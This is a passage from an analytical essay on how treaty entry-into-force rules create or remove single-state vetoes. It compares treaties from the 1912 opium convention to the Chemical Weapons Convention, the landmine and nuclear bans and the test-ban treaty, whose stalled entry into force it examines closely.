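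Once the threshold is met, the states that have ratified must still meet and vote to bring the treaty into force, and that vote also needs 600 points. The United States could therefore ratify the treaty and then block it in the vote. But the vote gives early ratifiers some protection, because a majority of them can look at who has joined before anyone is bound.

The United States would keep its veto for as long as the treaty lasted. The treaty ends if a withdrawal leaves the remaining parties with fewer than 550 points, and the other states together have only 513. The opium protocol had a similar rule and would have lapsed if departures left too few producers or manufacturers. Such rules continue to protect members after a treaty has begun, which ordinary entry-into-force clauses do not. But they also let a large member end the treaty for everyone by leaving.

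*OECD Releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention* (OECD Pillars) notes that US ratification of the convention would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. In January 2025, President Trump declared that the wider OECD tax deal had no force in the United States.

The United States' veto is easier to defend than Russia's, because almost half of the companies concerned have their headquarters there. Without the United States, the treaty would not cover much of what it was meant to cover. The points mainly gave legal form to the importance the country already had. Using points also let negotiators avoid naming it, which matters when some governments object to being singled out, as India and Israel did over the test ban.

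### Categories that change with events

A category clause describes the required states instead of naming them, so which states are required can change when the facts change. The agreement on the Unified Patent Court, which hears patent disputes for a group of European Union countries, is a good test because one of the required states left the Union before the court opened.

Member states signed the agreement in February 2013. It required 13 ratifications, including those of the three member states where the most European patents had been in effect in 2012. These were Germany, France and Britain. Britain ratified in April 2018 but withdrew its ratification in July 2020, after leaving the Union. The remaining governments held that "member states" now excluded Britain, so its place in the top three went to Italy, which had the next most patents and had already ratified.

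If the clause had named Britain, the other states would have needed to amend the agreement. They faced a similar problem with another provision, which named London as one of the court's seats, and in 2023 they decided to replace London with Milan.

But the category did not protect against delay by a required state that stayed in the Union. Germany's parliament approved the agreement in 2017, and a single lawyer challenged the law in the constitutional court. In 2020 the court struck it down because too few members of parliament had voted for it. Parliament approved the agreement again, and in 2021 the court rejected requests to block the new law. Germany then held back its ratification until preparations were complete, so it could control the starting date. The patent court opened in June 2023, more than ten years after the agreement was signed.

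Germany wanted the court throughout, and its final delay helped the others. Even so, the clause gave Germany, France and a third state a veto each, as a list of three names would have, and the category only determined which state was the third.

### Fallback rules and new treaties

Negotiators can also start with a strict condition and relax it if it fails. The Trans-Pacific Partnership required all twelve states to ratify at first, but after two years it would accept six, provided they held 85 per cent of the signatories' combined GDP. Any of the ten smaller economies could therefore delay the agreement for two years, but none could block it alone after that. The United States and Japan kept their vetoes because the 85 per cent requirement could not be met without both of them. Ramaker's unsuccessful proposal for the test ban went further and would have let any 75 states replace the named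 ones after five years.

If states know there is a fallback, they might wait for the deadline to pass instead of ratifying. The experiment by Gerber and colleagues suggests that this need not make the strict rule fail, but none of their players stood to lose from full membership, whereas a state that dislikes the treaty will wait.

A relaxed rule creates a different problem for a state that fears one rival, because the treaty can take effect without that rival. Pakistan wanted India bound by the test ban, and ratifications by 75 other states would not have reassured it. The Latin American nuclear-free-zone treaty dealt with this problem by letting each state decide whether to waive the requirement that all the others join.

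If the text has no usable fallback, the willing states can write a new treaty, as the eleven states left in the Pacific pact did. They kept most of the original text but suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted, and signed the new agreement in March 2018. It needed ratification by six signatories or half of them, whichever was fewer. It entered into force that December for Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand and Singapore, less than two years after the American withdrawal. The other five had joined by mid-2023.

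Conditions were unusually good because the group was small and the United States had formally left, so nobody was still waiting for it. Trade agreements also give their main benefits only to members, so the eleven could lower tariffs among themselves without extending the cuts to the United States. By contrast, states that stop testing nuclear weapons can't withhold the benefit from a state that continues.

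States had earlier got round a veto in drug control. The 1912 opium convention originally required ratification by every state that had attended the conference, which caused long delays. A special protocol then let willing states apply the convention among themselves, and China, the Netherlands and the United States began doing so in February 1915. Most of the others joined only as part of a much larger bargain. Under the peace treaties that followed the First World War, including Versailles, ratifying the peace also meant ratifying the opium convention.

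### Which designs remove the veto

| Treaty | Slack at the start | Who could block alone at the start | Time from adoption or signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles | 2 of 5 powers | Germany | 6 months |
| 1931 narcotics convention | 4 of 8 manufacturers | Nobody | 2 years |
| 1953 Opium Protocol | 4 of 7 producers, 6 of 9 manufacturers | Nobody | Almost 10 years |
| Kyoto Protocol | 45% of emissions | Nobody | 7 years |
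| Unified Patent Court | 0 of 3 states | Germany, France, Britain | 10 years |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership | 15% of output, after two years | United States, Japan | Never |
| Its successor | 5 of 11 signatories | Nobody | Under 10 months |
| OECD tax convention | 399 of 999 points | United States | Not in force |

Requiring only some of the listed states to ratify is the most reliable way to remove the individual veto, because if one refuses, the others can still meet the requirement. Several states can still block the treaty together, as the opium producers did, so the number of listed states that can stay out should exceed the number likely to refuse as a group. The drawback is that drafters give up control over which key states take part.

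If a treaty requires ratification by every state in a category, each of those states still has a veto, even though the treaty doesn't name them. The advantage of a category is that the requirement can adjust when a state leaves it. A fallback rule removes the veto if it can be met even when the largest state refuses to ratify. A new treaty that leaves out the refusing state also removes the veto, but only for states that still gain from going ahead without it.

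Where one or two states dominate an activity, a weighted threshold can't both guarantee that most of the activity is covered and prevent a veto. For a treaty to take effect without the largest state, the threshold can't exceed the other states' combined share. To keep the second-largest state from then having a veto, it can't exceed the share that remains without both of them. For Kyoto, that limit was 46.5 per cent, not far below the 55 per cent that negotiators chose. For the Trans-Pacific Partnership it would have been about 22 per cent of output, and for the OECD convention about 33 per cent of the points, counting Hong Kong's with China's. Thresholds that low would no longer ensure that the states that matter had joined.

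## Whether key states join a treaty that starts without them

If no single large state can block a treaty from taking effect, the treaty may start while a large state is still outside it. Supporters of naming required states expect that state to stay out and benefit from the treaty without taking on its obligations. Opponents expect it to join once the treaty is working, because staying out would mean missing decisions and perhaps losing trade. The Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States, which never joined. But the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which named no states, four days before it took effect, and Russia ratified it six months afterwards.

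### The chemical weapons ban and its 65 ratifications

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. It was to take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature in January 1993. Britain's ambassador to the test-ban talks had criticised this rule because it did not guarantee that any particular state would be a member.

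The minimum wait made no difference, because the ratifications took almost four years. Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, which set the treaty to take effect on 29 April 1997. When Hungary did so, neither the United States nor Russia, the only states that openly possessed chemical weapons, had ratified, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996). Russia's stockpile was about 40,000 tons. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly (1997) stressed the importance of both states being among the original members.

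The US and Russian governments already supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Reagan administration had proposed the first draft, the Bush administration had signed the final text, and Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised to speed up ratification in a joint statement printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1997). Their legislatures delayed it. *From Trigger Point to Entry into Force*, a September 1996 editorial in the Harvard Sussex Program's bulletin on the convention, reports that the US Senate was about to vote that month when Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, sent a letter setting conditions that could not be met. The White House had the vote postponed. In Russia, the main obstacle was the cost of destroying the stockpile, which the government then estimated at $3.3 billion.

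The editorial nevertheless predicted that more states would join once the convention was in force, because of the incentives for joining and the penalties for staying out. It added that nearly all the other large chemical producers had already ratified, which made those penalties more serious.

### Washington and the deadline

Once the start date was fixed, American officials could tell the Senate what the United States would lose by waiting. The State Department's spokesman, Nicholas Burns, said that prompt ratification would guarantee the country a seat on the 41-member Executive Council of the new Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). If it ratified late, it would have to accept decisions made without it. John Holum, the head of the US arms control agency, warned that allies would have to restrict trade in American chemicals and that companies could lose hundreds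 of millions of dollars in sales.

Senator Joe Biden explained the trade limits in the Senate debate of 23 April 1997, recorded in the Congressional Record (1997). Many chemicals used to make weapons also have ordinary industrial uses. Members would have to stop trading one group of them with non-members after three years, and might have to stop trading a second group after five. Biden said the United States had pushed for these limits because the Bush administration was sure the United States would join and wanted to penalise countries that didn't. The heads of 53 large American chemical companies signed a letter warning of lost sales.

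Opponents thought the deadline was a pressure tactic. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* called it "artificial", since the United States could ratify at any time after 29 April. The law did allow this, but Russia's experience later that year showed that latecomers lost something. Senator Jesse Helms rejected the argument that the United States should join because other countries had, and asked since when America had let Belgium, Luxembourg, France and Bangladesh dictate its security policy.

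Helms and his allies also tried to name states that had to ratify before the United States could join. One proposed condition required Russia to ratify and meet several other demands. Another required ratification by China, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran, Iraq and others. A senator who supported the treaty said in a Senate speech, printed in the Congressional Record, that the first condition would hold American membership hostage to hardliners in the Russian parliament. He quoted General Edward Rowny, a former arms negotiator, who said that American refusal would give the Russians "an excuse on a silver platter".

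Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) reports that the Senate removed both conditions and consented to ratification on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. The second condition would still be keeping the United States out today, because North Korea has never joined. China and Iran joined in 1997, and Libya, Iraq and Syria joined between 2004 and 2013.

It is hard to tell how many votes the deadline changed. The administration had accepted 28 other conditions, on matters such as search warrants and the use of tear gas. Dole announced his support on the day of the debate, once these were settled. Joining also required little military sacrifice, because the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons. The deadline probably had more effect on when the Senate voted. The Senate had put off the treaty once, and without a start date its leaders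 could easily have put it off again.

### Moscow, six months late

The treaty's supporters in Washington had argued that American ratification would bring Russia in. On 25 April, the day after the Senate voted, the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, postponed its own decision until later in the year, citing "very difficult economic conditions" (RFE/RL, 1997). In a message circulated by the United Nations, Russia told the convention's first conference of members that its difficulties were purely economic and that the Duma had passed a law on destroying the weapons, also on 25 April.

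By October, 100 states had joined, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. In a letter to the Duma, reproduced in the OPCW's *Address by the President of the Russian Federation to the State Duma* (1997), Yeltsin argued that Russia would have to destroy its weapons anyway, but that if it stayed out it would have to do so alone and under economic sanctions, which would cost more than membership. As a member, he wrote, Russia could get foreign help and influence how the rules applied to it, including the timetable for destruction. RFE/RL reported that a deputy foreign minister warned during the debate of sanctions against Russia's chemical industry. The Duma approved the convention on 31 October by 288 votes to 75, and Yeltsin deposited the ratification on 5 November.

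Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention late had already put Russia at a disadvantage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia and Iran Join CWC*. The OPCW had hired no Russian inspectors, and Russia could not expect a seat on the OPCW's council before May 1998 unless another Eastern European member gave one up. Russia's membership took effect on 5 December, the last day of a five-day conference, so it could vote only on that day. The conference was expected to discuss how much states should pay for inspections on their own territory, which was one of Russia's main concerns.

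Foreign money probably helped too. The Duma's approval relied on a promise that foreign governments would cover about 20 per cent of the cost of destruction, which Russian officials by then estimated at $5–6 billion. The United States had set aside $171.9 million for destruction projects in Russia. Yeltsin and his minister had reason to exaggerate the danger of sanctions, because they were trying to persuade a reluctant parliament. But they evidently thought the prospect of losing trade and influence would persuade its members, and they could not have made either argument if the convention had still needed Russia's ratification to take effect.

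If the convention had required both the United States and Russia to ratify, it might still have taken effect, since both governments wanted it, but only in May 1998, 180 days after Russia ratified and about a year later than it did. Until then, neither state would have risked missing out on a council seat or facing trade limits by staying out. The Senate would have had no deadline, and each legislature could have cited the other's delay as a reason to wait. A list of required states therefore removes the pressure that a treaty in force puts on outsiders, and a state that holds up the treaty loses only what the ratifiers also lose.

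Russia had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile by October 2017 (OPCW 2017). The United States finished in 2023.

### Landmines: a large treaty without the largest armies

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Canada and other governments negotiated it outside the UN's disarmament talks, where states that used mines could block a ban. The convention needed ratification by any 40 states, and it took effect in March 1999 without the United States, Russia or China. None of the three has joined since.

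The Ottawa landmine treaty has still done a great deal. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), which draws on the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor, counts 162 members as of December 2026. It reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines, and that 32 members have cleared every known minefield on their territory. Croatia declared its clearance complete in March 2026. Clearing a minefield in Croatia makes Croatians safer whatever Russia or China does, so members benefit even when the largest armies stay out. Some of these governments would have cleared their land without the treaty, but it gave them all deadlines.

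The effect on outsiders is less certain. Global Rift says that even the major holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines for years, and credits the norm that the convention set. The norm probably helped, but the United States had stopped exporting these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. President Clinton said in 1998 that the country would join by 2006 if it found suitable alternatives, but his successor dropped that aim, so even a government that was partly persuaded didn't join.

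Russia's conduct has been much worse. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively since 2014, and that their mass use since 2022 has given Russia an "asymmetric advantage". Landmine Monitor also lists Russia among the states that used them in the past year. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and links this partly to new use and production.

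Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the convention. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, in February 2026. Ukraine cannot leave yet, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. It says it has "suspended" the convention instead, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the text doesn't allow suspension.

These departures are good evidence for listing the states that must ratify. Russia's neighbours accepted a limit that Russia didn't, and left when they felt too threatened to keep to it. A clause naming Russia would have protected them from this, but it would also have kept the convention from taking effect anywhere. Five of them used the right to withdraw, while more than 160 states stayed in. Ukraine, the member that most needed that right, couldn't use it in time. A convention that starts without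 a dangerous rival therefore needs an exit that the rival's neighbours can use in time, although an easy exit also makes the ban less reliable in the wars where it would matter most.

### The nuclear weapons ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. States adopted it in 2017, and it took effect in January 2021, 90 days after the 50th ratification. It did not require any particular state to ratify first. The nuclear-armed states had stayed away from the negotiations, so requiring their ratification would have kept the treaty from taking effect.

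The nuclear weapons ban treaty had 75 members and 26 further signatories by its first review conference, which opened on 30 November 2026, according to a UN News report in allAfrica (2026). Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists among the absentees all nine nuclear-armed states, as well as NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection.

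The treaty has had no visible effect on the arsenals. The nine nuclear-armed states spent a record $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, 19 per cent more than the year before, according to *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion* by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). ICAN is the treaty's main champion, so it has no reason to exaggerate the treaty's failure to restrain these states. More than 12,000 warheads remain. The last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and no new agreement has replaced it.

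Members have achieved some things by themselves. At the review conference that ended on 4 December, they agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, though Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that governments put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Supporters also hope that the treaty will slowly make nuclear weapons less acceptable. Five years is a short time to judge that, and the mine ban suggests that a norm can influence some outsiders even if they do not join. But nearly all the members had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the ban added few new obligations for them, and it does not bind the states that have the weapons.

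Starting without the nuclear powers also exposed the members to little risk, because they gave up no weapons they were otherwise free to have. In such a case, letting a treaty take effect after a set number of ratifications does little harm and, for the same reason, achieves little. The risk would be greater under a treaty where a few nuclear-armed states disarmed while the others waited.

### Whether penalties can replace a list

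The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best test of whether trade penalties can replace a list of states that must ratify. Barrett attributes much of the protocol's success to these penalties. Members had to ban imports of ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later restrictions covered exports and products such as refrigerators. China and India, the two largest developing countries, stayed outside at first but joined in 1991 and 1992. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified.

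The protocol combined the penalties with a two-thirds consumption threshold. When it took effect in January 1989, the United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and the European Community had all ratified, so a country that stayed out would lose access to most of the world's large markets.

Suppose an outsider in the five-state game loses 1.25 for each member that stops trading with it, and ignore what the members themselves lose. The outsider would lose a net 4 by joining, so it will join only if the total trade penalty for staying out is larger than 4.

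| Members already in | Total penalty on an outsider | Does it pay to join? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | No |
| 2 | 2.5 | No |
| 3 | 3.75 | No |
| 4 | 5 | Yes |

A treaty that starts with three members would stay at three or collapse, while one that starts with four would soon have all five. With the penalty, the treaty doesn't need to list all five as states that must ratify, but it still needs a condition that brings in four at once.

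The effect of a trade penalty on non-members also depends on which states join. Sixty-five states with no chemical industry could have brought the Chemical Weapons Convention into force, and American companies would have lost few sales. The convention put pressure on Washington because its early members included the main trading partners of the United States. Those partners were not the states with the most chemical weapons, so the states that make a penalty effective can differ from the states a list would name. The convention's threshold only counted ratifications, so it didn't guarantee that major trading partners would be among the first members. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds consumption threshold made that more likely, because large consumers of the chemicals were usually important markets too.

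Penalties also have to threaten something the outsider values more than its freedom to act. Treaty members can threaten to cut off civilian trade in industrial chemicals, which is large, but there is almost no civilian trade in landmines. Members of the nuclear ban could in theory restrict other trade with the nuclear powers, but those powers and their allies include most of the world's largest economies, so the members would suffer more. A government that thinks its survival depends on nuclear weapons would probably accept large economic losses to keep them.

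China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after its members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help developing countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals, so penalties were not the only reason they joined. Russia also got help with its costs under the Chemical Weapons Convention. All three countries were bargaining over terms rather than opposing the treaties themselves.

### What separates the cases

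| Treaty | Main powers outside at the start | Their governments' view | Cost of staying out | Value to members without them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Russia | In favour | Lost trade, influence and aid | Moderate | Joined in six months |
| Montreal Protocol | China, India | Willing, with financial help | Lost trade | High | Joined within four years |
| Mine Ban Convention | United States, Russia, China | Mostly opposed | Mainly reputation | High for most, but not for Russia's neighbours | None has joined |
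| Nuclear weapons ban | All nine nuclear-armed states | Opposed | Mainly reputation | Low | None has joined |

Four treaties are too few to separate the effect of penalties from that of prior support, since the two successes had both and the two failures had little of either. The chemical weapons case suggests that they work together. Presidents who already wanted the treaty could use the penalties for staying out to press reluctant legislators. Without a government that supported the treaty, the same penalties might have produced only resentment like Helms's.

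A list of required states would have been a poor choice for the chemical weapons treaty. The two powers already supported the treaty, so they were likely to join eventually, and a start date gave them a reason to hurry. The nuclear powers were unlikely to join the nuclear weapons treaty under any clause, so naming them would have kept that treaty from taking effect without putting any more pressure on them.

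If the powers are likely to stay out for good, the case for starting without them depends on what the others can achieve alone. Most members of the mine ban gained even without the powers, by clearing their own land and destroying weapons they didn't need. But membership became a growing danger for some states. Estonia, for example, had given up mines that might have helped defend it against a neighbour that had kept its own.

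## What is lost while a treaty waits

Waiting for a listed state to ratify does less harm when other states can carry out much of the treaty in the meantime, as they often can. During the nuclear test ban's thirty-year wait, its signatories have built most of its monitoring system, and none has openly tested a nuclear weapon since signing. But since October 2025 the United States and Russia have both threatened to test again, and nobody can yet use the treaty's inspections to check accusations of secret tests.

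### What a signature already requires

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention gives a treaty some effect before it enters into force. A state that has signed must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose "until it shall have made its intention clear not to become a party". A state that has ratified has the same duty, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed".

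This duty suits the test ban unusually well, because the treaty has one central rule and a single explosion would break it. In September 2016 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states jointly said that a test explosion would "defeat the object or purpose" of the treaty. The UN Security Council acknowledged their statement in a resolution that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). Russia accepted that it still had a signatory's obligations after it withdrew its ratification (TASS, *Russia intends to continue to comply with nuclear test moratorium — Foreign Ministry*).

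Article 18 doesn't apply to states that never signed, which for the test ban include India, Pakistan and North Korea. It also prohibits only acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, so signatories don't have to meet every obligation in the text. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* reports that the US State Department has accused China of frequently blocking data from monitoring stations on its territory. A signatory could probably do that without breaching Article 18.

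A signatory can also end the duty by announcing that it will not join. The United States did this in 2002 with the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed at the end of 2000. It has made no such announcement about the test ban treaty (CTBT). In 2025 it told the UN that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification", and because it said "currently", its duty probably remains in place.

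A state that ratified in 1998 could argue that its duty under Article 18 has lapsed because thirty years is too long a delay. It would then be freer to test than a state that had only signed. A court might well reject such a strange result, but the wording allows the argument.

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention offers a stronger remedy, provisional application. States can apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force if the treaty allows this or the negotiating states agree to it separately. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which set the main rules of world trade, was applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. But unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can stop applying a treaty provisionally just by notifying the others that it does not intend to join.

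The test ban's negotiators dropped Austria's proposal for provisional application, and Russia has continued to oppose the idea, insisting in a statement on the website of the treaty's preparatory organisation, CTBTO (2022), that the treaty "can never be fulfilled on a temporary basis". Yet the signatories had already started part of the work by setting up the CTBTO through a separate decision, so that the monitoring system would be ready when the treaty took effect. It has been running the system ever since.

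### What works already

The CTBTO had certified 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities by February 2026. They detect shocks in the ground and sound waves in the oceans and the air, and they sample the air for radioactive material. Floyd (2026) reports in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the system can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. The system detected all six of North Korea's tests.

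Nuclear testing has almost stopped. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) counts 2,056 nuclear tests between 1945 and 2017. All but ten took place before the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out those ten. The average has fallen from about 40 tests a year before the treaty to one every three years since.

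Each of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states now observes a moratorium, a unilateral promise not to test, which it can withdraw. India and Pakistan have had moratoria since 1998, and North Korea announced one in 2018 (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026).

| Part of the test ban | Now | Once in force |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on explosions | Signatories' duty under Article 18, and moratoria | Binding on every member |
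| Monitoring | Running, with 307 of 337 facilities certified | Running, as a permanent part of the treaty |
| Questions about suspicious events | Answers are voluntary | Members have a formal right to ask for clarification |
| On-site inspections | None | At short notice, if enough members of the executive council agree |
| Leaving | An announcement is enough | Six months' notice, with reasons |

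### The accusation nobody can check

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior American arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the test by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, describes his statement as the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory. China called the accusation "completely groundless".

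Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said the same day that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this in China's defence, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026). But the stations can't reliably identify very small explosions, so Floyd's statement did not clear China. On 17 February another American official gave an exact time and a seismic magnitude of 2.75. Floyd (2026) then confirmed two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but said they were far too weak for the data alone to show what had caused them.

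NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and it could not "confirm or refute" the accusation. Decoupling would make such a test harder to identify. Liang cites an American study that found decoupling in rock might reduce a test's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40. A test of 300 tonnes would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes, well below the level the system can reliably identify.

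Inspectors who reached the site within weeks might have settled the matter by looking for radioactive gas and fresh underground damage. They would find much less now, more than six years later. The United States also waited until 2026 to make the accusation publicly, so the lack of inspections is not the only reason the dispute remains open.

A treaty without a list would not by itself have opened China's test site to inspectors either, because inspections apply only to members and China has not ratified. If the treaty had required only a set number of ratifications, it would probably have taken effect without China or the United States. Inspectors could then have gone to Russia, assuming Russia had still ratified. The United States has also accused Russia of very small nuclear tests, and Britain or France could have requested an inspection there.

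### The threats to test again

The American threat came before the accusation against China. In late October 2025, shortly after President Putin announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the testing of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Putin's announcements concerned tests of delivery systems, which involve no nuclear explosion, and it was unclear whether Trump meant tests of that kind or explosive ones. Within days his energy secretary said there would be no nuclear explosions, but the White House did not confirm this.

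Around the same time, the United States voted for the first time against the UN's annual resolution supporting the test ban. The vote was 168 to 1, with three abstentions (Rusten, 2026, *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*). Putin ordered his military to draw up options for resuming tests, but said Russia would test only if another state tested first.

The American threat remains. *The CTBT at 30* (Kimball, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an internal planning document from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, included carrying out Trump's order before the end of 2028. Kimball considers the threat real but thinks opposition at home and abroad limits what the administration can do. In a speech a month earlier, published as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), he said the administration had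 taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing but was still exploring its options.

There have also been signs of caution. On 30 September the NNSA set off a chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the US and China had discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities, which China had first proposed. They had also discussed visits to test sites, according to the Chinese outlet Guancha's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), but the talks were informal and had produced no agreement.

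Russia's ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in November that it would be too optimistic to rule out new nuclear tests and that Russia would respond if another state tested. He also said that responsible conduct by the nuclear powers could prevent new tests, as RIA Novosti's *Россия примет меры при возобновления ядерных испытаний, заявил Ульянов* (2026) reports. By early December 2026, no state had openly broken its testing moratorium.

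If the test ban had been in force for the United States, a government that wanted to test would have had to withdraw first, with six months' notice. The notice period might not have delayed a test, since American laboratories estimate that even a limited one would take 6 to 10 months to prepare. The main difference would have been political, because the president would have had to leave a treaty that the Senate had approved. Good Morning America reports that Floyd wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together, though six other states would still have to ratify before the treaty could take effect.

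### Does the norm need the law?

The list has done little harm if states would refrain from testing even without the treaty in force. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, describes the test ban as "still functioning" because its signatories comply with it. Even India and Pakistan, which refused to sign, have not tested since 1998. Russia and China deny that they have tested in secret instead of defending a right to test, which suggests that they expect an admission to harm them. DiNanno's accusation supports this, since he said China hid its test because it knew that testing broke its commitments.

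The restraint on nuclear testing may be fragile because states have never turned it into binding law. The moratoria depend on one another. A Russian diplomat told the Security Council in 2021 that Russia would keep its moratorium if the other nuclear powers kept theirs, and that a voluntary moratorium "cannot replace legal obligations", as TASS reported. Two years later Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty. Rusten expects that a test by any of the five would probably lead others to follow. A false accusation of testing could have the same effect if a government believed it and had no way to check.

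It is hard to choose between these readings, because states have other reasons not to test. The US energy and defence secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that the country has no technical need for explosive tests, because computer simulation and other experiments are enough. The United States also has data from 1,030 tests and Russia from 715, but China has data from only 45, so China would have more to learn if everyone started testing again. The last Soviet test was in 1990 and the last American one in 1992, before negotiations on the treaty began. American and Russian restraint is therefore weak evidence that the norm matters.

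China's restraint is better evidence, because China has more to gain from testing. Rusten thinks China is extremely unlikely to be the first of the three to abandon its moratorium. But China could be refraining only because it expects the United States and Russia to respond. And if the American accusation is true, China has refrained only from testing openly.

Comparing states by whether they signed or ratified doesn't settle the question either. Since 1996 no state that signed has openly tested, whether or not it ratified, and all the known tests were by states that had not signed. Signing may have restrained states from testing, or the states that wanted to test may have refused to sign.

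The clearest evidence for the norm would come from a state that had a strong technical reason to test and still refrained. If American laboratories found a serious warhead fault that they could not resolve by simulation, and the government accepted the loss rather than test, concern about breaking the norm would be a more plausible explanation than it is today. If one of the five tested deliberately and the others condemned it but did not follow, that would be evidence that their restraint depends less on reciprocity than their statements suggest. None of the five resumed testing after the Indian and Pakistani tests in 1998 or North Korea's later ones, but they had little to gain by doing so.

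An older treaty suggests that states can show restraint during a long wait, though they grow more suspicious of each other. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not take effect until 1990. Both said they would keep to the limit in the meantime. The United States nevertheless said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it, and the two argued for years over how to measure the size of an explosion from a distance. In 1988 they let each other's scientists take measurements at their test sites. They then agreed on stricter verification rules and ratified the treaty.

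The evidence so far favours the first reading for large tests. These have been easy to detect and the main powers have had little reason to carry them out, so the lack of a binding ban has done little harm. That could change quickly if a major power decided it needed to test. The second reading is already more convincing for very small tests, because monitoring from a distance cannot settle accusations and states have no agreed right to inspect the sites.

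### When waiting is cheap

Waiting does little harm when states lose little by keeping to a treaty's limits and can see whether others are doing so. It also does less harm when an older agreement still applies, as the original treaty on conventional forces in Europe did while its adapted version went unratified. Waiting does much more harm when a treaty depends on inspections. A government may be willing to stop building a weapon while it waits, but it is unlikely to destroy its stocks if nobody can check that its rivals are destroying theirs.

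If the signatories of an agreement on ozone-depleting chemicals keep producing the chemicals until it takes effect, they add to damage that lasts for decades. A limit on a new weapon may achieve little if it takes effect only after several states have built the weapon. Article 18 is a poor substitute for a treaty in force, because a state that continues its existing production or research has not clearly defeated the treaty's purpose.

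States can reduce what is lost while a treaty waits by starting the urgent parts early. Kimball proposes adding monitoring stations near former test sites and putting neutron detectors at the sites to show whether a small experiment has produced a chain reaction. In May 2026, the United States, Britain and France called for talks on better ways to detect tests of any size. Such measures would not require changing the test ban's entry-into-force clause, but the states whose sites they would cover, including China and Russia, would have to consent.

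## Whether a short list escapes the problem

Defenders of naming can reply that the test ban treaty had a bad list. It named 44 states, including India, which had already said it would not ratify. If that was the only problem, a treaty that names two or five well-chosen states should run little risk of being blocked.

### The arithmetic of a list

If each of the *n* listed states decides independently and has the same chance *p* of ratifying within some period, the chance that all of them ratify in that period is *pⁿ*.

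| States listed | All ratify, if each is 95% likely to | All ratify, if each is 90% likely to | Chance each state needs for the treaty to have even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 71% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 87% |
| 12 | 54% | 28% | 94% |
| 44 | 10% | 1% | 98% |

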